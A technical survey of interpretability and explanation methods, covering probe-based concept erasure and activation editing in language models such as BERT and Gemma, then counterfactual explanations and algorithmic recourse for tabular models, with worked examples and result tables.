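Suppose a probe has weights w = (0.6, 0.8) and no bias, and an activation is h = (2, 1). The probe's score is w·h = 2, which is positive, so it predicts the first class. Because w has length 1, the projection is

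h − (w·h)w = (2, 1) − 2(0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6).

The new score is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. Every other activation also gets a score of 0, so the probe can no longer tell the activations apart. In two dimensions, a second projection would usually reduce every activation to zero, but the BERT activations in this study have 768 dimensions.

Elazar and colleagues erased six properties from BERT's last layer and measured how often it still predicted the right word. Removing any directions from an activation might lower accuracy, so they also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. The table gives accuracies in percent. BERT's accuracy before any erasure was about 94%.

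| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy | Word prediction after erasure | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation to another word | 738 | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech (45 tags) | 585 | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech (12 tags) | 264 | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name, such as person or place | 133 | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
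| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Probes decode phrase boundaries with accuracy well above the 59% achieved by always guessing the more common class, yet erasing this information slightly improved word prediction. Erasing the 12 part-of-speech tags lowered word-prediction accuracy by 32 points, far more than removing random directions did. Across the six properties, probe accuracy did not correlate with how much erasure hurt word prediction.

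The result for grammatical relations is much less clear, because removing any 738 of the 768 dimensions destroys almost all the information. Elazar and colleagues also added the true label back to each erased activation and retrained the final prediction step, which should restore BERT's accuracy if the erasure had removed only the intended property. Accuracy recovered fully for the 12 part-of-speech tags but reached only 74% for grammatical relations, so erasing grammatical relations had also removed other information.

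In these tests, BERT could see the word it had to predict. When the word was hidden, as in most of BERT's training, removing the 12 tags lowered accuracy from 57% to 33%. Accuracy on determiners, such as "the", fell from 82% to 17%, while accuracy on nouns fell only from 43% to 34%. BERT often predicted content words in place of grammatical words, such as "rotate" instead of "and".

### Erasure with the smallest change

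INLP may need dozens of steps, and each one can remove useful information along with the property. *LEACE* (2023), short for "least-squares concept erasure", gives a formula that removes the property in one step. The formula follows from a theorem that erasure succeeds, meaning no linear probe can do better than a constant guess on any convex loss, if and only if every class has the same average activation.

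One half of the proof relies on the fact that, with a convex loss, a linear probe's average loss on a class is at least as large as its loss on that class's average activation. If all the classes have the same average, the probe can do no better than a constant guess, because its output for that average is the same for every class.

Many transformations make the class averages equal, and LEACE is the linear one (allowing for a constant shift) that changes the activations least in mean squared distance. For two classes, the formula reduces to

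r(h) = h − [dᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ) / dᵀΣ⁻¹d] d,

where d is the difference between the class averages, μ is the overall average, and Σ is the covariance of all the activations. LEACE therefore moves each activation only along d, by an amount that takes the correlations between dimensions into account.

In the earlier example of four true and four false statements, d = (4, 0) and Σ has rows (9, 4) and (4, 5). The formula turns an activation (h₁, h₂) into (0.8h₂, h₂). The true statement at (5, 3) and the false one at (1, 3) both move to (2.4, 3), and every other true statement also ends up at the same point as a false one. The average squared change is 5.8. Setting the first number to zero would also make the averages of the true and false statements equal, but the average squared change would be 9.

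No probe of any kind could separate the classes in this example, but LEACE guarantees this only for linear probes. In the earlier example of subjects and verbs that match in number, a multilayer probe can separate the two classes even when their average activations are the same. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can also still partly rank cases by class after erasure. If three positive cases score 1, 1 and −2 and all the negative ones score 0, both classes average 0 but the AUROC is 2/3.

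*LEACE* repeats the BERT experiment for part of speech, erasing it from one layer at a time. INLP removed 360 dimensions and still left some of the information linearly readable, while LEACE removed 17. Erasure with INLP did the most damage at layer 6, whereas erasure with LEACE had only a mild effect before layer 8 and did the most damage at layer 11. Because INLP removed so much other information, its peak at layer 6 is poor evidence of where BERT uses part of speech.

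### Editing an activation

Instead of erasing a property, a researcher can change its value. In the two-dimensional example, subtracting the component along w twice moves the activation to the other side of the probe's boundary:

h − 2(w·h)w = (2, 1) − 4(0.6, 0.8) = (−0.4, −2.2).

The score is now −2, so the probe predicts the second class as strongly as it predicted the first. If the classes are singular and plural subjects, a network that uses this information should now prefer a plural verb.

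An edited activation is a counterfactual inside the network. It shows what the network would have done with the same input if one layer had represented a plural subject. Unlike in the search for a counterfactual explanation, the researcher first flips the probe's prediction and then checks whether the output changes accordingly.

Belinkov describes an early experiment of this kind by Giulianelli and colleagues, *Under the Hood* (2018). They trained a probe to predict subject-verb number agreement from a language model's activations, then changed the activations using the probe's gradients, which show how a small change to each activation would affect the probe's error. This had little effect on the model's predictions overall but improved them on sentences designed to test agreement, so the model seems to have used the information. Tucker, Qian and Levy, in *What if This Modified That?* (2021),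 also used a probe's gradients to make what they called counterfactual representations.

The best-known experiments of this kind use Othello-GPT, a network trained only to predict the next move in a list of moves from the board game Othello. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) reports that non-linear probes could read the state of the board from the network's activations. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) recounts that the researchers then edited the activations to represent a different board, and the predicted moves changed accordingly. This is stronger evidence that the network uses the information than a drop in accuracy would be, because damage to the network would be unlikely to produce moves that suit the new board.

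*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) later found that a linear probe can read the board when the labels are "mine", "yours" and "empty" instead of "black", "white" and "empty". Whether a black piece is "mine" depends on whose turn it is, and a linear probe generally cannot combine color and turn. The new labels also made the activations easier to edit, since adding simple vectors to them was enough to control the predicted moves.

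### Which parts of a truth probe affect the answer

A probe's direction can affect the model's output even if much of the information the probe detects does not. *Decodability is Not Causality* distinguishes the two for a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The model was told to answer incorrectly and then judged whether factual statements were true or false. The probe separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98.

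To break the probe into parts, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that approximates each activation as a sum of a few directions from a long list. These directions are called features, and here the list had 16,384. They ranked the features in two ways:

- **Alignment with the probe:** the size of w·d_i, where w is the probe's weight vector and d_i is the direction of feature i.
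- **Sensitivity of the output:** how much a small change in the feature's strength would change the model's preference for "True" over "False", averaged over the statements.

Only 12 of the 100 features that the probe weights most heavily were also among the 100 to which the output is most sensitive. The overlap stayed between 11% and 14% for lists of 16 to 200 features. This is far more than chance, which would give fewer than one shared feature in 100.

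The researchers then subtracted features from the activations at layer 20 and counted how many answers flipped. Removing 16 features that were high on both lists flipped 13% of answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing equal numbers of features that were high only on the probe's list flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. Every output was still a valid "True" or "False". Repeated runs with 16 features gave the following averages.

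| Removed from the activations | Answers flipped (%) |
|---|---|
| The whole probe direction | 18.1 |
| 16 features chosen by alignment and how strongly they fire | 17.6 |
| 16 features high on both lists | 12.1 |
| 16 features most aligned with the probe | 6.1 |
| 16 features to which the output is most sensitive | 5.4 |
| 16 random features | 0.8 |

The first row shows that the probe's direction affects the model's answers. The probe's weights alone are a poor guide to which features produce that effect, partly because a well-aligned feature contributes little if it rarely fires. The researchers selected the shared features partly for their effect on the output, but this sensitivity alone does not explain the result, because the features with the highest sensitivity flipped only 5.4% of answers.

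The flips also lowered the model's accuracy from 40% to 33%. Of the 90 flips among 800 statements, 86 went from "True" to "False". Removing these features took away a push towards "True", but this does not show that the probe detects truth rather than a confound. The size of the effect also depends on how many features the researcher removes. Removing 96 shared features flipped 31% of answers, but removing all 126 flipped only 10%, because the lowest-ranked ones pushed the answer the other way. The experiment covers one model and one layer.

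### Decoding and steering in concept hierarchies

The gap between what a probe can decode and what the network uses also varies between models. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (Sakata, Ito and colleagues, 2026) studied facts such as "Tokyo is in Japan" and "Japan is in Eastern Asia". For each "parent", such as Japan, it derived a direction from a linear approximation of how the model turns its activation for the "child", such as Tokyo, into its activation for the parent.

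They tested the directions in two ways. To decode a parent, they chose the direction whose inner product with the child's activation was largest. To steer the model, they edited the activation of "Paris" in "Paris is part of" at every layer, subtracting the direction for France and adding the one for Germany. They counted the edit as a success if the model then gave Germany a higher probability than France.

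On Llama 3.1 8B, decoding succeeded in 75% of cases and steering in 56%, while random changes of the same size succeeded in 0.14%. The standard for steering is fairly lenient. The intended parent became the model's first choice among the options in 31% of cases, up from 1% before the edit.

In Qwen3 14B, decoding the activations gave the correct parent for 80% of organisms, but steering worked for only 12%. For people, the figures were 85% and 25%. In Llama 3.2 3B, by contrast, decoding worked for 90% of organisms and steering for 65%. Qwen3 14B may still use information about the hierarchy, but along directions that this method did not find.

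Some of the successful edits also changed facts that the researchers had not targeted. After an edit changed the country of Tiberias from Israel to Morocco, Llama 3.1 8B also gave Northern Africa a higher probability than Western Asia as the region, and Africa a higher probability than Asia as the continent. In the hardest tests on places, where the country, region and continent should all have changed, the edits succeeded 30%, 56% and 63% of the time, respectively. An edit that only made the word "Morocco" more likely would not explain the changes to the continent. However, the success rates were calculated separately, so they do not show that all three levels consistently changed together for each place.

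### Removing too much or too little

All these experiments assume that the intervention changes the intended property and little else. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) shows how erasing a property can make a network appear to use it when it does not.

Suppose a network represents a person as (2, 1), where the first number encodes gender and the second profession, and predicts the profession from the sign of the second number alone. If a probe for gender learns the direction w = (0.6, 0.8), erasing that direction by projection changes (2, 1) to (0.8, −0.6). The second number changes sign, so the prediction flips even though the network never used gender. This happens because the probe gives profession a weight of 0.8.

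This weight is exaggerated, but Kumar and colleagues prove that a probe can give some weight to a correlated feature even when the concept's own features would allow perfect accuracy. A common way to train a linear classifier is to maximise its margin, the distance between the boundary and the nearest examples. If a correlated feature helps to separate those examples, including it widens the margin, so the probe uses it.

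They tested this on classifiers trained only on examples with a single value of the concept, so the classifiers did not use it. One classifier decided whether two sentences contradict each other, and the concept was the presence of negation words. Erasing the concept with INLP should have had no effect, but accuracy fell to chance whenever negation was correlated with contradiction in the data that INLP used. In two similar experiments with tweets, accuracy fell below 60%. A researcher using amnesic probing would have wrongly concluded that the classifiers relied on the concept.

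Removing random directions does not guard against this mistake, since random directions are unlikely to line up with the features that matter for the task. Adding the true label back is a better check, because a gender label cannot fully replace lost information about profession. Training the probe on data in which the property is uncorrelated with the output also helps. This prevented the collapse to chance in the negation experiment, but in an artificial dataset, repeated projection eventually destroyed the classifier's accuracy even without a correlation.

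Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measure both kinds of failure. Completeness is how fully an intervention changes the intended property, and preservation (which they call selectivity, a different quantity from a probe's selectivity on control tasks) is how little it changes other properties. Both range from 0 to 1, and their harmonic mean gives a reliability score:

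R = 2CS / (C + S).

They tested BERT on sentences such as "the boy with the keys ___ the door", where the verb must agree with "boy". They changed the grammatical number of the subject and checked whether the number of the other noun, "keys", stayed the same. To measure this, they trained separate probes on other sentences in which the two nouns' numbers were uncorrelated. The table gives the results at BERT's last layer, with each method at its most reliable setting.

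| Method | Type | Completeness | Preservation | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Linear editing | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Non-linear editing, using gradients | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| INLP | Linear erasure | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Linear erasure | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

AlterRep uses the same linear classifiers as INLP but moves the activation across their boundaries instead of onto them. BERT originally predicted the right verb form in 98.6% of cases, but at most settings AlterRep made it predict the wrong one almost every time. No method was reliable at every layer. Non-linear editing was the most reliable in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep was the most reliable in layers 10 to 12.

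These results favour editing over erasure, but they cover one model and one simple task, and Canby and colleagues did not test LEACE. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) applies the same scores to editing methods on two other language models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Pythia-70M.

### Activations that no input produces

Erasure may have scored badly partly because of how Canby and colleagues measured it. English has no version of "the boy" that is neither singular nor plural, so no sentence would give BERT an activation without grammatical number. The probes used to evaluate erasure were not trained on such activations, and neither were BERT's later layers. The output may therefore change because the activation is unusual rather than because the network needed the property. Altered images and texts raise a similar problem when they are unrealistic.

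This objection applies less to editing, because "the boys" is an ordinary input. But an edited activation may still differ from the one the plural sentence would produce. For example, (−0.4, −2.2) may not be close to any activation the network computes for real sentences.

Researchers can at least check for gross damage. In the Gemma experiment, removing the shared features took away only 5.7% of the activation's length on average. Removing the 16 features most aligned with the probe took away 13.9% but flipped fewer answers, so the size of the change does not explain why removing the shared features flipped more. Researchers can also swap in an activation from a real input, as Marks and Tegmark did when they chose token positions. The new activation is realistic in itself, but it also carries over everything else that differs between the two inputs.

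### Dormant pathways

Editing can also change the output through a part of the network that normally plays no role in the behaviour. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, call this an interpretability illusion.

For example, suppose the first number in an activation is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, but no later layer reads it. The second number strongly affects the output but is 0 for every statement. The network therefore makes no use of truth at this layer. A researcher now edits a false statement's activation, (−1, 0), along the diagonal direction v = (1, 1)/√2, so that its component along v matches that of a true statement at (1, 0). The components are −0.71 and 0.71, so the edit adds √2 times v:

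(−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1).

The second number is now 1, so the output changes. The diagonal direction also separates true from false statements perfectly, but this is because the first number correlates with truth, while the effect on the output comes from the second. Results from a probe and an intervention could therefore wrongly suggest that the network uses truth. This mistake is most likely when a researcher searches for whichever direction has the most effect. A mass-mean probe would avoid it here, because the class averages differ only in the first number.

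Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) dispute this account in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that the definition is too broad because even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions. They also attribute the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their interventions. The arithmetic of the example is correct either way, and the dispute is over how often real networks behave like this and how to recognise it. In the example, measuring how much each part of the edited direction varies on ordinary inputs would expose the problem, because the second number never varies.

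### Backup computation

A network may use a property even if erasing it has no effect. A later layer may compute the property again, perhaps from other words in the sentence, and so act as a backup, like the second assassin in the earlier example.

Elazar and colleagues found signs of such recovery in BERT. They erased information about the 12 part-of-speech tags from one layer and trained new probes on the layers after it. When BERT could see the word and they erased the tags from one of the first seven layers, the later probes were only 6 to 13 percentage points less accurate than without the erasure. Later layers either rebuilt the information or took non-linear traces that INLP had missed and made them linearly readable again. When the word was hidden and they erased the tags from layer 2, later layers recovered much less, and the probes reached only 33% to 42% accuracy.

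Erasing phrase boundaries from BERT's last layer did not reduce accuracy. Backup computation cannot explain this, because no later layer remains to restore the boundaries, but BERT may have used them in earlier layers. When the word was hidden, erasing phrase boundaries from the middle layers reduced accuracy, most clearly at layers 5 and 7 for the start of a phrase and at layer 6 for the end. The result at the last layer therefore shows only that BERT does not need the information at that point.

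One remedy is to erase the property at every layer. *LEACE* does this with a procedure called concept scrubbing, which erases the property from the first layer, runs the next layer on the result, erases the property again, and so on. If a layer rebuilds the property, scrubbing removes it before the next layer can read it linearly. The table gives the prediction error of three language models, in bits per byte of text, after scrubbing part of speech. The last column gives the error of a simple predictor that uses only token frequencies.

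| Model | Original | Random directions removed | Part of speech scrubbed | Token frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 2.66 |

The increases in error are large, while removing random directions has almost no effect, so the models probably rely heavily on part of speech. But the estimate depends on the erasure method. An older method, which does not adjust for correlations between dimensions, raised LLaMA 7B's error to 3.24, compared with 1.73 for LEACE. The result for Pythia 12B also suggests that even LEACE damages other information, since a model that had lost only part of speech should still predict text at least as well as token frequencies do.

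## Finding the smallest input change that flips a decision

A researcher looking for a counterfactual explanation changes a network's input rather than its activations. The procedure is easiest to follow with tabular data, such as loan applications, where each input is a short row of named features. Raising an applicant's income is a meaningful change by itself, unlike changing one pixel of a photograph.

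Wachter and colleagues want such explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it and act on it. These aims require different explanations. Someone contesting a refusal needs to know which recorded facts it depended on, including facts that nobody can change, while someone who wants to act needs to know about a change they can make.

### The optimisation problem

Let x be the original input, x′ the altered one and d(x, x′) a distance between them. The task is to

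minimise d(x, x′), subject to the model giving the desired output for x′.

A counterfactual x′ is valid if it flips the decision, and minimal if no other valid counterfactual is closer to the original input. *Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) also allows the condition that x′ be a plausible input.

Wachter and colleagues fold the condition into a single objective, where f(x′) is the model's score and y′ the score they want:

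min over x′, max over λ, of λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′).

The search keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts the input, the reverse of training. The first term penalises missing the target score, the second penalises moving away from the original input, and λ sets the balance between them. If x′ misses the target, the total grows without limit as λ increases, so the minimum must lie at an input that hits the target. In practice, Wachter and colleagues solve for x′, raise λ, and repeat until the score is close enough to the target.

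Suppose a bank scores applicants by

score = 0.04 × income (in thousands of pounds) − 0.5 × missed payments − 1,

and approves scores of 0 or above. An applicant with an income of 30 and one missed payment scores −0.3. Raising income to 37.5 brings the score to 0, and removing the missed payment brings it to 0.2, so either change flips the decision.

The table shows the effect of λ when the search can change only income, the target is 0, and the distance is the change in income divided by 10.

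| λ | Best income | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 30 (no change) | −0.3 |
| 10 | 34.4 | −0.125 |
| 100 | 37.2 | −0.0125 |
| 1,000 | 37.47 | −0.00125 |

When λ is small, leaving the input unchanged gives a lower loss than moving it towards the target. Even when λ is 1,000, the score is slightly too low for the bank to approve the loan. A researcher therefore has to run the model on the changed input to check that the decision flips, and may need to set the target slightly past the decision boundary.

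The squared term also penalises overshooting. If the search removed the missed payment, a large λ would make it lower income to 25 as well, to bring the score back down from 0.2 to exactly 0. That makes sense for someone asking how to get a particular score, but an applicant only needs to be approved. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, use a hinge loss instead:

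max(0, 1 − z·s),

where s is the model's raw score before it becomes a probability, and z is 1 if the desired answer is "yes" and −1 if it is "no". For a desired "yes", the penalty disappears once s reaches 1, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.73. This favours answers safely past the boundary, but they may require a larger change than necessary.

### Choosing a distance

Income in thousands and a count of missed payments are on different scales, so adding up the raw changes would make little sense. As a first choice, Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by the feature's median absolute deviation (MAD):

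d(x, x′) = Σ |x_k − x′_k| / MAD_k, summed over the features k,

MAD_k = the median of |x_k − median(x_k)| over the people in the dataset.

If five applicants have incomes of 20, 25, 35, 45 and 60, the median is 35. The absolute deviations from it are 15, 10, 0, 10 and 25, so the median absolute deviation (MAD) is 10. If the richest applicant earned 600 instead, the MAD would still be 10, but the standard deviation would be far larger. The MAD is zero when more than half of the applicants share the same value, which could easily happen with missed payments. The researcher would then need another scale.

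In the loan example, suppose the MAD is 1 for missed payments and either 10 or 5 for income.

| Change | New score | Distance if income MAD is 10 | Distance if income MAD is 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income from 30 to 37.5 | 0 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| Missed payments from 1 to 0 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 |

If the MAD is 5 instead of 10, the explanation changes from the applicant's income being too low to the applicant having missed a payment. The model and the applicant are the same, and the MAD could be lower simply because the bank compared the applicant with a group whose incomes were more alike. Both counterfactuals are true of the model, but which one is the smallest change depends on how distance is measured.

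Wachter and colleagues found larger differences in a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade-point average (GPA) and entrance exam score. They asked what input values would give each student an average predicted grade. The answers below are for one student whose predicted grade was above average.

| Distance | GPA | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
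| Original values | 3.7 | 48.0 |
| Squared differences, unscaled | −1.6 | 45.9 |
| Squared differences, scaled by standard deviation | 3.5 | 33.1 |
| Absolute differences, scaled by MAD | 3.7 | 32.4 |

The unscaled distance gives an impossible GPA, because GPAs span a much smaller range than exam scores, so even a huge change in GPA adds little to the distance. The distance scaled by median absolute deviation (MAD) leaves GPA unchanged. Sums of absolute differences tend to concentrate the change in a few features, while sums of squared differences favour small changes to many features.

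Features that take only certain values need separate treatment. If the search treated missed payments as continuous, it would reduce them from 1 to 0.4. With an income MAD of 10, the distance would be 0.6, less than for either real option, but nobody can have 0.4 missed payments. In the law school data, race was coded as 0 or 1, and the first search returned values such as 0.9 and −0.3. Wachter and colleagues fixed this by running the search once for each permitted value and keeping the closest result.

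For categories such as occupation, Mothilal and colleagues count any change as a distance of 1, because how common a category is is a poor guide to how hard it is to enter. *CEL* (2026), a software library and benchmark, combines the Euclidean distance for continuous features with a count of changed categories, weighting each by the number of features of that type. A method that minimises the MAD distance may therefore not score best on this benchmark.

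### Fewer changes and more alternatives

An explanation that changes two features is easier to follow than one that changes ten. Researchers call changing few features sparsity. The number of changed features is hard to minimise by following gradients, because it jumps whenever a feature moves away from its original value. Mothilal and colleagues therefore wait until the search is finished, then restore continuous features that have changed only slightly, one at a time, stopping before the decision flips back.

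Wachter and colleagues start the search from several random points, and suggest offering an applicant the different solutions as alternatives. Mothilal and colleagues' method, DiCE, instead searches for k counterfactuals c₁, …, c_k together, by minimising

(1/k) Σ loss(c_i) + (λ₁/k) Σ d(c_i, x) − λ₂ det(K), where K_ij = 1 / (1 + d(c_i, c_j)).

The first two terms are the average hinge loss and the average distance from the original. The determinant det(K) measures how much the counterfactuals differ from one another. For two counterfactuals a distance d apart, it equals 1 − 1/(1 + d)², which is 0 if they are identical and approaches 1 as they move apart. In the loan example with an income MAD of 10, raising income to 37.5 and removing the missed payment are 1.75 apart, so det(K) is 0.87. Raising income to 37.5 and raising it to 38.5 are only 0.1 apart, so det(K) is 0.17.

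Mothilal and colleagues tested DiCE on small neural networks trained on four datasets about bail, income, credit risk and loans. Nearly all of its counterfactuals were valid and distinct, even when it generated ten per person. Random restarts did much worse on the bail data, where most of the ten counterfactuals were duplicates or invalid. However, DiCE's counterfactuals were further from the original inputs, because a varied set must include some that are not the closest.

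Some recent methods train a generative model to produce counterfactuals. *CounterFlowNet* (2026) compares this approach with optimisation and sampling, and reports that its own generative method balances validity and diversity better. *FlowCF* (2026), another generative method, measures distance and sparsity only over the counterfactuals that flip the decision, and reports the share that flip it separately. Comparing methods on average distance alone can mislead, because a method that fails on the people who need the largest changes will look better than one that finds a counterfactual for everyone.

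### Features that cannot change

With an income MAD of 5, the loan applicant's closest counterfactual has no missed payments. This could help the applicant contest the decision if the bank recorded the missed payment by mistake, but an applicant who did miss the payment can't act on it. If missed payments are held fixed, the search returns an income of 37.5 instead.

A counterfactual is actionable if the person could make the change. DiCE lets users list the features that may change and set a permitted range for each. Other methods add constraints to the optimisation problem, for example that birthplace must stay the same or that age can only increase. Users can also give features that are harder to change more weight in the distance measure.

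These restrictions can hide which inputs the model depends on. In the law school example, the counterfactuals for two Black students raised their exam scores but also changed their race to white, which showed that the network's predictions for them depended on race. A search that kept race fixed would have given more practical advice but missed this dependence.

### Changes that affect other features

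The methods so far treat features as if each could change alone. In DiCE's results on the income data, over a third of the counterfactuals that changed a person's education were infeasible, mostly because they added a degree without raising the person's age. Mothilal and colleagues removed such cases after the search, but note that building the constraint into the search would be more efficient.

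Karimi and colleagues argue that a nearest counterfactual tells people where they need to get to, but not how to get there. In their example, a bank grants a loan if salary plus five times the bank balance is at least $225,000. An applicant has a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000. One nearby counterfactual raises the balance to $30,000. But suppose people save 30% of their salary, so that balance = 0.3 × salary + U, where U stands for everything else that affects the balance. The effect of a raise then takes three steps to calculate:

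1. **Abduction.** Work out U for this applicant: 25,000 − 0.3 × 75,000 = 2,500.
2. **Action.** Set the salary to its new value, $85,000.
3. **Prediction.** Recalculate the balance: 0.3 × 85,000 + 2,500 = 28,000.

The total is now 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = 225,000, so a raise of $10,000 is enough. Without the extra savings, the applicant would need a raise of $25,000. Karimi and colleagues measure the size of an action by dividing the change by the feature's range, and on this measure the raise is about half the size of adding $5,000 to the balance directly. But the raise leaves the applicant further from the original profile, because it changes both features. Karimi and colleagues therefore minimise the size of the action rather than the distance between profiles.

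If the causal model is correct, the easiest action found this way never takes more effort than one taken from a nearest counterfactual. Karimi and colleagues compared the two for 50 people whom a model had classed as credit risks. Actions from nearest counterfactuals took 39% more effort on average for a logistic regression and 65% more for a decision tree. These figures depend on how effort is measured and on the causal equations, which the researchers estimated with linear regression. For one man, the nearest counterfactual was to wait six years, while the easier action was to wait one year and borrow $800 less.

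Causal links also allow a feature to change even if nobody can change it directly. A credit score, for example, may rise when savings do. Karimi and colleagues distinguish such features from immutable ones such as race, because a search that held the credit score fixed would miss part of the benefit of saving.

Other links make advice fail, as in a lending example from *Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim, 2026). The lender approves people whose income exceeds their spending by at least 1. Someone with an income of 1 and spending of 0.5 would need an extra 0.5 of income if their spending stayed the same. If spending rises by α for each extra unit of income, they need 0.5/(1 − α) more. That is twice as much when α is 0.5, and no raise is enough when α is 1 or more.

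Data about other people may not be enough to predict how a change will affect a particular applicant. Plečko and colleagues construct two causal models in which a lender approves anyone whose value of W is at least 1. A person can change X from 0 to 1, and U is a hidden factor distributed symmetrically around zero. When X is 0, W = U in both models. When X is 1, W = 1 + U in the first model and 1 − U in the second. The two models produce the same data because U is symmetric. But for someone with X = 0 and W = −0.5, changing X to 1 gives W = 0.5 and a refusal in the first model, and W = 1.5 and an approval in the second.

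Hidden factors can also change before a second application. Plečko and colleagues compare this to a student who fails an exam, goes to office hours and retakes it two weeks later. The student's ability is probably the same, but sleep and stress may differ. So advice about a future application can usually give only a probability of success, even if the counterfactual is certainly true of the model today.

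Wachter and colleagues deliberately left out causal models because accurate ones are hard to build and explain. They also point out that someone checking a record for errors can reasonably treat the errors as independent, since a mistake in the recorded income does not change the recorded balance. This is a good defence if people want to contest a decision, but a weak one if they want to act on the explanation. More recent methods still face this difficulty. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) models what happens when people follow the advice, but assumes that the causal model is known.

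### Gradient, query-only and exact search

The available search methods depend on how much access the researcher has to the model.

| Method | What it needs | Does it guarantee a minimal answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient search | The model's gradients | Not in general |
| Query-only search | The model's outputs | No |
| Exact solver | The whole model, in a form the solver can handle | Yes, for the stated distance and constraints |

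Gradient search repeatedly makes small changes to the input that lower the objective. Wachter and colleagues used Adam, a standard algorithm for training neural networks. The same approach produces adversarial examples, which are images changed slightly to fool a classifier. With a linear model and continuous features, any local minimum is also the global one. A neural network can have many local minima, so Wachter and colleagues ran the search from several random starting points and kept the best result. *CONFEX* (2025) notes that gradient search may not return the closest answer, or may fail to find a valid one. Gradient search also doesn't work directly on decision trees, because their output changes only in jumps.

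Query-only search suits an auditor who can submit applications to a model but cannot see inside it. The DiCE library now includes several such methods. *GLANCE* (2024) describes the simplest, which changes randomly chosen features and tests whether the decision flips. Another is a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the most promising candidates. *GLANCE* rejected it as too slow, whereas *On the Robustness of Sparse Counterfactual Explanations to Adverse Perturbations* (2022) chose it because it performed much better in preliminary tests. Neither method is guaranteed to find the smallest change, since an untested input closer to the original might also flip the decision.

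An exact solver can rule this out because it works with the model's formula. *Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Consequential Decisions* (2019) translates the model and the distance into logical statements and uses a solver to check whether any counterfactual exists within a given distance. For the loan applicant with an income MAD of 10, the solver finds a counterfactual within a distance of 1, none within 0.5, and one within 0.75. Further checks narrow the range until the smallest distance is known to any desired precision. Despite the title, the method needs full access to the model.

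Mixed-integer linear programming (MILP), another exact approach, handles problems with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. *CONFEX* explains that MILP can represent linear models, decision trees, and neural networks whose units output the larger of zero and their input. If a valid counterfactual exists, the solver is guaranteed to find a closest one. Researchers can restrict which features may change, or find alternatives by excluding earlier answers and solving again.

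Exact search has become much faster for tree ensembles, which combine the outputs of many decision trees and are widely used on tabular data. Each tree compares features with fixed thresholds, so changing an income without crossing a threshold never changes the output. A solver therefore has to consider only a finite number of intervals. *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles* (Khouna, Emine and colleagues, 2026) presents a solver that uses this fact. It is based on constraint programming, which repeatedly eliminates values that cannot be part of a solution. For ensembles of 100 trees that average their scores, the median time to find an answer and prove it minimal ranged from 1.4 to 11.6 seconds across ten datasets, compared with 5.8 to 61.9 seconds for the leading MILP method.

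They also tested a constraint that excludes inputs a standard outlier detector flags as unusual. It raised the share of minimal counterfactuals that counted as plausible from between 18% and 96%, depending on the dataset, to 100%, but it also raised the median times to between 9.3 and 43.4 seconds. A counterfactual proven to be minimal may therefore be unrealistic unless the researcher builds realism into the problem.

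In *Counterfactual Maps*, Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2026) do most of the computation in advance. They divide the input space into boxes within which the ensemble always gives the same answer, then index the boxes so that a program can quickly find the nearest one with the desired answer. The table compares this method with DiCE's query-only search on ensembles of 100 trees, with 1,000 inputs per dataset. The distance ratio is DiCE's average distance relative to the true minimum, counting only cases where DiCE found a valid counterfactual.

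| Task | DiCE failures (%) | DiCE distance ratio | Exact method: preparation (seconds) | Exact method: 1,000 answers (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recidivism | 15.1 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| Credit risk | 16.6 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 17.6 |
| Medical (BC) | 2.2 | 2.8 | 557 | 45.2 |
| Medical (PD) | 1.0 | 4.4 | 467 | 32.1 |
| Seed varieties | 1.0 | 4.8 | 120 | 8.5 |

A ratio of 4.8 would mean telling the loan applicant to earn £36,000 more when £7,500 would be enough. The errors can also vary between people, so some get nearly minimal advice while others get advice far more demanding than they need. DiCE does worse partly because it has limited access to the model, but even EECE, a heuristic that uses the structure of the trees, had average ratios of up to 2.3.

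Preparation takes longer for larger ensembles, reaching 6,633 seconds for 1,000 deeper trees on one medical dataset. Stopping after a million boxes cut this to 180 seconds, and the method could still prove that every change it found was the smallest possible. To do so, it compares how far the input is from the nearest known box with the desired decision and from the nearest unexplored region. If the known box is at least as close, no unexplored region can contain a closer one.

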